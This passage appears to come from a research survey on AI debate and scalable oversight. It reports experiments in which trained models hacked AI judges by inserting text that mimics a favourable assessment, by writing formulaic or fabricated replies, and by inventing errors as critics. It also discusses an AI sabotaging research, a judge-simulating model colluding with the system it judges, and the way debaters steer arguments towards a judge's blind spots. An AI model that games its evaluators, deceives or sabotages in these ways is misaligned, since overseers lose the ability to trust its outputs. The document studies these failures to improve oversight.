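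These estimates need some caution. An assistant has more reason to palter about a bad product, so some of the loss may come from the product rather than the paltering. An AI model labelled the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of people who labelled a sample 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but those people agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The increases were also much smaller on two other sets of questions, with paltering up by 7.9 per cent on one and 4.1 per cent on the other.

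The models are also old. The newer models that Giannouris and colleagues tested rarely left unfavourable facts out of short summaries, but they did slant the wording. Slanted wording may therefore be the place to look for the effects of approval training in current systems.

### Training on an AI judge's approval

An AI judge can score far more answers than people can, which also gives a model more chances to find the judge's errors. Zhou had Qwen3 4B write answers to school mathematics problems, judge them without seeing the correct answers, and train on its own verdicts. After two rounds, the share of answers it passed had risen from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share that were correct was still about 20 per cent.

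Accuracy was that low because Zhou had told the model to answer briefly, without working through the problem at length. This left a lot of room for judge hacking. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *r* the share of right answers it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. Here it reached 74 of a possible 80 points. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84 per cent accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. Judge hacking is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model often gets wrong, which are also the tasks where a developer most needs a reliable judge.

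A control run, in which the reward came from the correct answers, produced no such inflation. The judge-trained model's errors also fooled judges that had played no part in its training. A Gemma judge accepted 76 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 92 per cent afterwards. Even for a panel of three judges from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44 to 65 per cent. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both writer and judge, however, judge hacking appeared in only three of five runs.

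Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not help much, as it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer first cut that figure to about 1 per cent, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. But this judge could solve 97 per cent of the problems itself. The method is less useful when the judge cannot answer the question or when a conclusion can be partly right. Every error in this experiment was a wrong number, so the experiment did not test accurate statements that leave a false impression.

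Zhou's judges assessed answers that can be checked. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with no answer key, such as creative writing. They trained smaller judges to reproduce a large model's scores, which served as the standard. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the large model about equally well.

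The two kinds of judge behaved very differently once other models trained against them. Models trained against the judges that scored without reasoning first earned higher and higher rewards, while the large model's ratings of them fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges were also rated highly by the large model, which looked like success. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these models had learned a formulaic reply that did not do what the user asked. Several judges still rated it highly.

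One such model, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90 per cent of its comparisons on a public creative writing test scored by a different AI judge, ranking above several much stronger models. Its replies contained fabricated claims, so this was not truthful persuasion. But the experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, and that a second judge may also miss the problem.

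### Adding a critic during training

Debate is supposed to counter this by training an opponent to expose answers that would otherwise fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on difficult competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

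The training worked as follows:

1. The model, acting as solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes out of eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

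The comparison condition had no critic, and the judge read only the solution. The researchers trained a third model on the correct answers to show roughly how well training could work with a perfect reward. In the other conditions, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It equals 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts have no relation to the truth. Unlike simple accuracy, it is not inflated when a judge accepts almost everything and most answers are correct.

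Without a critic, the judge's reliability fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on unseen problems rose and then declined. Its solutions increasingly used an authoritative tone and included text made to look like a favourable assessment. By the time training was 60 per cent complete, nearly all of them contained such text. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

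With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and training without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point gain. Without the correct answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training then. However, to keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in judge hacking may reflect slower learning. The figures also come from only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one trained on the correct answers.

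The selection calculation suggests one way a critic could raise accuracy without teaching the solver any mathematics. If critiques remove some of an answer's appeal, appeal varies less and truth has more influence on selection. When truth has a standard deviation of 0.5, reducing that of appeal from 1 to 0.5 raises the gain in truth from about 0.6 to 0.9 and cuts the gain in appeal from 2.2 to 0.9. The researchers similarly suspect that a more reliable judge lets the solver learn mathematics for longer before it starts learning persuasion.

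Models may also learn to persuade a judge more easily than they learn to answer correctly. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts had less trouble persuading the judge on them. A judge probably makes similar errors from one question to the next, while the mathematics differs. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

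Two simpler remedies failed. Breaking solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster judge hacking, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. This is discouraging for RLHF, which commonly relies on such comparisons.

### The critic can hack the judge too

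A critic earns its reward by convincing the same fallible judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. All three limits worked, though critics with 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. They also acknowledge that a cap may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

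Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. It was trained with either instructions to confirm correct solutions or instructions to present the strongest case against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either set of instructions, because conceding earned no reward. Some of its later objections were trivial complaints about ambiguous wording in the problem.

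Other objections, the closest thing in the experiment to truthful persuasion, pointed to steps that the solver really had skipped. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer. An accurate complaint about a missing step could therefore persuade the judge to reject a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues scored final answers, so their results do not show how often this happened.

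Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a misleading critic is acceptable because developers will keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to make the solver produce work that survives any attack. This makes sense if the aim is to train a good solver, but it is less reassuring if people read the debate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, because the critic has been trained to object to everything.

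Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows the same weakness more clearly. It also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge got worse at recognising correct solutions. The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse, because a judge that rejects too many solutions may still accept correct ones more often than wrong ones.

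The DeepMind team attributes part of the difference to the other experiment's problems, which were easier and mostly ones the solver could already answer. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it has to win some other way. The DeepMind problems gave both players more to learn, and the word limit kept the critic from using its easiest way to cheat.

A weaker judge makes the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, critics invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy under the weakened judge to almost the level reached by training against the normal judge without replies. But the replies were full of emphatic language and accusations, so the better verdicts did not come from a more honest exchange.

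In a further test, the researchers trained a critic on the correct answers, first to classify solutions as right or wrong and then to convince the judge of the right verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or hard to change. An opponent that recognises a misleading answer may therefore still fail to get the judge to reject it.

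### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined what a judge needs to benefit from a critic. It involved no training. In five pairings, a stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was consultancy, where the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

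| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, critics lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often it rejected correct ones. This helps training because a model learns to produce more wrong solutions like those the judge accepts.

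In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written. For example, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

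The experiment cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because it has only five pairings and the conditions fail together. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds a mathematics task and summarises the pattern as a threshold, with debate helping once the judge is capable enough.

Results differ on how much debate is needed. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic countered judge hacking on programming and formal proofs, but that selecting the critiques most damaging to the solver added almost nothing. A rebuttal by the solver raised accuracy on two of Arcadia's three tasks and lowered it on the third, formal proofs. By contrast, in the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic.

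The amount of optimisation may explain this. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions can exploit a weakness only if one of those solutions already does. A solver trained over many steps can discover how to get past a fixed critic. A single independent critique may therefore be enough to label existing answers, but a solver in training probably needs a critic that keeps adapting.

All of these critics faced answers that were either right or wrong, and the wrong ones contained an error they could point to. A slanted but accurate account contains no such error. The judge's checks would expose an objection that a critic invented, but not one that is accurate and merely unimportant.

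## Debate rules designed for judges who make systematic errors

Debate rules can help by making a persuader state the false claim that its slanted account only implies, such as that the ten trials as a whole favour the new drug. Theorists have mostly studied such rules for *recursive debate*, in which debaters repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones until a person can judge one directly.

### Splitting a claim until a person can judge it

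One debater splits its claim into parts that together imply it, and the opponent picks a part to dispute. The first debater then splits that part, and so on. The debate about how many primes lie below a huge number worked this way.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and a second system reviewing it says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code, and says the library behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to check the version number and doesn't need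 to understand the rest of the code.

Recursion alone does not stop the drug persuader, because the opponent has to dispute one of the persuader's statements about the four favourable trials, and those statements are all true. Barnes and Christiano report this problem in *Debate update* (2020), from tests with human debaters and judges. They responded by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. The opponent can then dispute the inference from the claims to the answer, and argue that four favourable trials prove little when six others were unfavourable. But the judge still has to decide whether the opponent is right, and her biases can affect that decision too.

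Barnes and Christiano also introduced *cross-examination*, which makes ambiguous statements harder to exploit. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot pick the most convenient meaning.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

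None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, suppose Alice dishonestly claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these 100 claims is false, but not which one. If he picks one at random, there is a 99% chance that it is true.

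Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. She can be 99 per cent confident in each one while knowing that the argument as a whole fails. An obfuscated argument can therefore be close to truthful persuasion, because the speaker may believe every claim in it except the conclusion.

A rule that Bob wins whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere would not work, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long but correct argument. The two cases look much the same to the judge, because in both, one debater says the argument probably has no serious flaw, the other says it probably does, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

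Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might learn to distrust arguments like the one about factors. But for every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one. To build one, the debater finds a related claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater asserts this claim as support for the answer and repeats the process many times. Some of the claims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

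Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two, and less than half of each came to about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the simplest claims was between nearly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable to expect. Even a slight bias could reverse a verdict that depends on so small a difference.

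### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
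4. She splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. The rules measure that error against his own estimates in the next round or, in the last round, against the person's answer.

Suppose Alice again claims that a number is prime and splits the search for factors into ten ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor, so each has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was. Bob doesn't know where it is either, but he wins because he has described his uncertainty accurately.

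If Alice is honest and can answer every subclaim, Bob can't gain overall by giving true subclaims low probabilities. Either he continues until a person's answer contradicts him, or he switches to more accurate probabilities partway through and contradicts his earlier ones. The points at stake grow with each round, so Alice then gains more than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims do not lead to large errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρδ of being wrong, however the errors are related. A low ρ means that the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that an honest estimator can win on average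 against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does.

In their example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. For the old drug, reversing one of its six favourable trials would remove the majority, so ρ is 6. If a program is secure only when all ten of its components are secure, ρ is 10, the highest possible value for ten subclaims.

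Stability also affects how quickly debaters can learn. Suppose each claim rests on five subclaims and the debate has four rounds. An opponent who searches at random for a single false claim will find it about once in 5⁴, or 625, debates. If the conclusion fails only when at least three of the five subclaims are false, ρ is 5/3, and training needs on the order of (5/3)⁴, or about 8, debates to get a useful signal.

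Bob can defeat an unstable argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its subclaims, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerate this because such defeats make the procedure less useful but don't cause it to accept false claims. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims, which tend to be unstable, with computer-checked proofs. Another limitation is that their bound on Bob's extra computation includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

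The first version of the theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition. Training also might not produce the behaviour the theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover-estimator games and found that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

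The theorem also takes the person's final answer as correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same framework and represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a device that answers any question. Holland and colleagues let the oracle's answers vary at random, which allows for random errors but not for bias. A debate that reproduces what a person's answers imply will also reproduce that person's biases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work.

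### Steering a debate towards the judge's errors

Recursion can make a small number of systematic errors much more damaging. Suppose Alice defends a true claim by splitting it in two, then splitting each half, and so on until she has 128 claims simple enough to judge. The judge would wrongly reject 1 per cent of such claims. If Bob picks one of the 128 to dispute at random, he wins 1 per cent of the time. If Bob knows which claims the judge gets wrong, he wins whenever the 128 include at least one of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72 per cent.

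Alice can do something similar when her claim is false. She decides how to split it, so she can look for a split that puts the falsehood in a part the judge will accept. Both tactics are more effective because the verdict in a debate can rest on very few judgements, so one wrong judgement can reverse it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate's transcript the judge has to inspect and finds that very few are enough. For questions that depend on all *n* bits of their input, the number must grow at least in proportion to log *n*, which grows very slowly.

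According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) explains that debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, though they can make the problem worse when the jurors share a bias.

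### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes changing the rules so that an argument cannot depend on a small number of wrong judgements. He sets the problem up as follows:

1. Treat the human judge as an oracle *H* that answers questions with some randomness.
2. Start with a procedure that would be safe if *H* made no errors, or only random ones.
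3. Assume that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones.
4. Let Alice argue that a statement is true and Bob that it is false.
5. Let Bob mark a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
6. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, let Bob replace her answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any changes Bob makes. When her statement is false, Bob can mark exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and replace her answers with the correct ones. The procedure then runs as if the judge had made no errors, so Alice loses. The designers of the debate don't need to know where the errors are, as long as Bob does.

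Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. Alice's claim is true only if more than half of 1,000 relevant questions have the answer yes. Only 500 do, but the judge wrongly answers yes to another 100. Bob overrules those 100 answers, which brings the count from 600 back to 500, so Alice loses.

The rule also defeats some true claims. If 650 of the answers really are yes, but the judge gets 100 of them wrong, Alice starts with 550. Bob can then overrule another 100, leaving her with 450. She can be sure of winning only if more than 700 answers really are yes, enough to cover both the judge's errors and Bob's changes. Like prover-estimator debate, the proposal guards against false claims by letting true claims with too little support lose.

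Bob also needs a practical way to mark his questions, because a list covering every possible question would be far too long. Irving suggests adapting the idea of cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, they ask Cliff whether to mark it, then restore him to his original state so that his answers stay consistent. They also test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many.

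However, Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how, because different parts of an argument may depend on the same questions. The guarantee is also weaker for debaters with limited computing power, who can mark only sets of questions they can describe efficiently.

### Which questions to count

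The proposal depends heavily on the choice of μ. A judge who is wrong about 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions has an error rate of 1 per cent, but if the debaters steer every debate to those 100 questions, she is wrong every time.

If developers apply Bob's limit to ordinary questions, he can mark all 100 and correct the judge's errors. But he can instead mark any other 100 questions, including every question that a particular true claim depends on. If they apply it to the questions that come up in debates, he can overrule the judge on only 1 per cent of those, while the judge may be wrong about all of them. Irving points out that developers can learn what trained debaters ask by watching them, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. With either distribution, the limit on the judge's errors is still an assumption.

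In one of two objections he raised in the comments on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how developers could measure ε by experiment when, for many of the questions they care about, nobody has the right answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that they could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a question to larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also knew μ, which he considers hard to know, they would learn something about ε by comparing the two sets of answers.

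Irving's other suggestion was to choose the largest ε that still leaves the system useful. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on, say, AI safety research, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this was not ideal, and the largest usable ε may still give too little protection. If the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of questions and the system stops being useful when ε reaches 2 per cent, developers will choose a value below 2 per cent and leave most of her errors in place.

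Dai's other objection used an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice wants to show that one program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle's answer to every one of them. Alice then cannot win unless she proves her claim without the oracle.

The drug question has the same problem. Questions about these two drugs make up far less than 1 per cent of the questions people ordinarily answer, so Bob could overrule every judgement about them. Developers could avoid this by restricting μ to questions about drug trials. But a judge with selection neglect may be wrong about many of those questions, so narrowing μ enough to make the rule useful can make a small ε implausible.

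### Human error in a debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper. Developers train it through debate and continue that training while it works.

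The case rests on four claims: that training has taught the system to debate well, that a system which debates well is right most of the time, that it stays this accurate during use, and that its remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

Human error matters most to the claim that debating well leads to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an impossibly long procedure in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. Debate is supposed to reach the same conclusion much faster. Obfuscated arguments could prevent debate from reaching that conclusion, and if the judges are biased, the conclusion could be wrong even if debate reaches it.

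Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they concentrate on systematic ones. In their plan, an AI model simulates the human judges, so developers would have to show that people's systematic errors are small enough and that the model reproduces human judgements closely enough.

Trial debates on mathematics could provide some evidence about people's errors, because researchers know the right answers. But people may make different errors on questions that nobody can check. Developers could look for known biases on those questions but would miss unknown ones, and it is unclear how much error the argument can tolerate. The model that simulates the judges might also deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. One proposed improvement would let debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong. This would suit biases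 that researchers already understand, whereas Irving's rule is meant for cases where they don't know where the errors are.

The plan is particularly weak against misleading truths. Before using a paper, developers would run several debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, and accept it only if it passed every time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that subtly misleading true claims and poor framing might still get through. Repeating the debate might not help, because a framing that exploits a stable bias could survive every time. By contrast, a false claim that judges miss at random 10 per cent of the time has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving five debates.

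A system might also sabotage research gradually by spreading misleading statements over many papers. Resetting the data centre after each task would make such sabotage harder to coordinate, and debating the system's actions while it prepares a paper might catch some problems earlier. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure, and conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

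### Combining evidence that shares a weakness

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals of its own). Together the papers may be very reassuring if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they could all be misleading for the same reason.

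The difference can be very large. Suppose the system starts with a 50 per cent chance of scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a harmless system passes 80 per cent of the time and a scheming one 40 per cent, and the system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, and a scheming system would then pass as often as a harmless one, the probability falls only to about 17 per cent. Further tests based on the same theory could not bring it below one in six.

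An assessor who reports 0.1 per cent has committed correlation neglect. The connection is much harder to see here than in the case of the judge who counted four reports of one trial as four trials, because these are ten separate studies with their own data. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can be connected even when no two papers are correlated, and that these connections can change suddenly as AI systems gain new abilities. AI researchers could make the problem worse by using models that share training data and weaknesses to produce more papers than people can review.

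Debate works best when the smaller claims logically imply the larger one, because a single false part is then enough to refute the argument. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment doesn't have this structure. Each part yields a probability, and the conclusion depends on how the uncertainties are related. A debate could confirm that ten papers are each accurate without revealing that they all depend on the same theory. Splitting the question helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and some parts remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

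Prover-estimator debate partly represents these connections, because Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims in a round. But ten papers have 1,024 combinations, and forty have about a trillion. When Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, only its own probability carries over to the next round, so its connections to the others can be lost.

Scientists often discover such errors when later results contradict their conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety researchers can rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, which uses *Bayesian belief networks* to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose testing new debate procedures on questions that only experts can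 answer and where the evidence is strongly correlated.

They also propose having an AI system replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones that capture what researchers have learned. A second system would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first would score higher the better those predictions were. People would have fewer papers to check and fewer connections to consider. But if all the original papers relied on the same mistaken theory, the first system could score well by writing new papers that relied on it too.

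## Preparing, assisting and combining judges

Debate rules are meant to limit the damage from a judge's errors. Developers can also try to reduce the errors themselves by warning or training judges, putting several on a panel, giving them AI assistants, or asking for a verdict only once the consequences are known.

### Telling a judge to disregard something

Courts regularly ask people to ignore things they have already heard, so lawyers and psychologists have studied whether people can. Legal training does not remove the biases that make this hard. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked American magistrate judges how much to award a man badly injured by a truck. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because his damages supposedly fell below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request had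 no merit, but the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

The same three researchers then tested whether judges could ignore information that the law forbids them to use. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that they mostly could not. Demands made during settlement talks, privileged conversations with a lawyer and a plaintiff's criminal record all influenced judges' decisions, even when the judges had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. But the judges did ignore evidence that police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. A blog post about the research, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), gives figures for an experiment with a suppressed statement. Of the judges who knew about the statement, 20.7 per cent convicted,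 compared with 17.7 per cent of those who did not know about it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Jurors have similar trouble. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, concludes that telling jurors to ignore evidence does not eliminate its effect, though they may comply more if the judge explains why. Lawyers who disputed a piece of evidence made it more influential if the judge then allowed it. Similarly, a debater who objects to a true but misleading statement risks only drawing attention to it if the objection fails.

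Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that when people fail to ignore information, the reason is often that they don't want to ignore it, rather than that they cannot forget it. In two classic experiments on this kind of bias, about 70 per cent of participants thought that using the information they were supposed to ignore would make their answers more accurate. In another experiment, people said in advance whether they would use such information, and only those who wanted to use it showed the bias.

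Dietvorst and Simonsohn then had 571 people act as jurors in a murder case. The evidence was weak apart from an intercepted phone call in which the defendant confessed. Many jurors ignored the call when the judge said the recording was unreliable, but fewer did when he said police had intercepted it without a warrant. Guilty votes fell when he also explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants.

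Inadmissible evidence is often true and relevant, so a juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a reason to use it. A judge who learns that twelve reports describe only four trials has no such reason to count them as twelve trials. An explanation may therefore work better against correlation neglect than the court research suggests. It should work less well against anchoring, which persists even when people know that a number is worthless.

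### Asking a better question

General advice to be fair seems to achieve little. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing, and telling participants to be as objective as possible did not change this. They were less biased when told to ask, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

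A judge in the drug case could ask what the persuader would have shown her if the old drug were safer. Suppose she knows there were ten trials and the persuader has room for exactly four. It will find at least four trials favouring the new drug about 95 per cent of the time if the new drug is safer, and about 62 per cent of the time if the old one is. Seeing four such trials should therefore multiply her odds by only 0.95/0.62, or about 1.5. This raises her confidence that the new drug is safer from 50 to 60 per cent, rather than to the 84 per cent she reaches by taking the four trials at face value.

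The same method reduces anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that German car experts gave higher estimates of a used car's value when a customer suggested a high price than when he suggested a low one. The effect shrank considerably, but did not disappear, when the customer also asked the experts what might be wrong with his figure.

These experts knew enough about cars to think of reasons, but a judge who doesn't know the subject may struggle to do so. In experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, published in 2002, people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently found this difficult and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. A judge who cannot think of an objection may likewise conclude that there isn't one.

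With a checklist, the judge doesn't have to come up with the questions. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie and colleagues, 2007) recommended checklists to courts, based mainly on experiments showing that judges often rely on intuition rather than on tests of checklists themselves. A checklist for AI debates might ask whether two reports share a source, how many studies exist, and whether the debater answered the question or only a similar one. But a checklist covers only the biases its designers know about, and a persuader that trains against judges who use it will learn which slanted arguments pass every item.

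### More accurate or only more suspicious

*Inoculation* prepares people for manipulation by showing them a weakened example of it and explaining how it works. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s, and researchers have since turned it into online games and short videos. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues used seven studies with nearly 30,000 participants to test videos about techniques such as false dilemmas and emotional language. People who watched the videos recognised the techniques more often, including in a test on YouTube, where the gain averaged about 5 per cent.

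This approach is better suited than fact-checking to countering truthful persuasion, because viewers can learn to spot a technique even when the statements are true. But recognising a technique does not guarantee a better verdict, as Liu and colleagues' detective debates showed.

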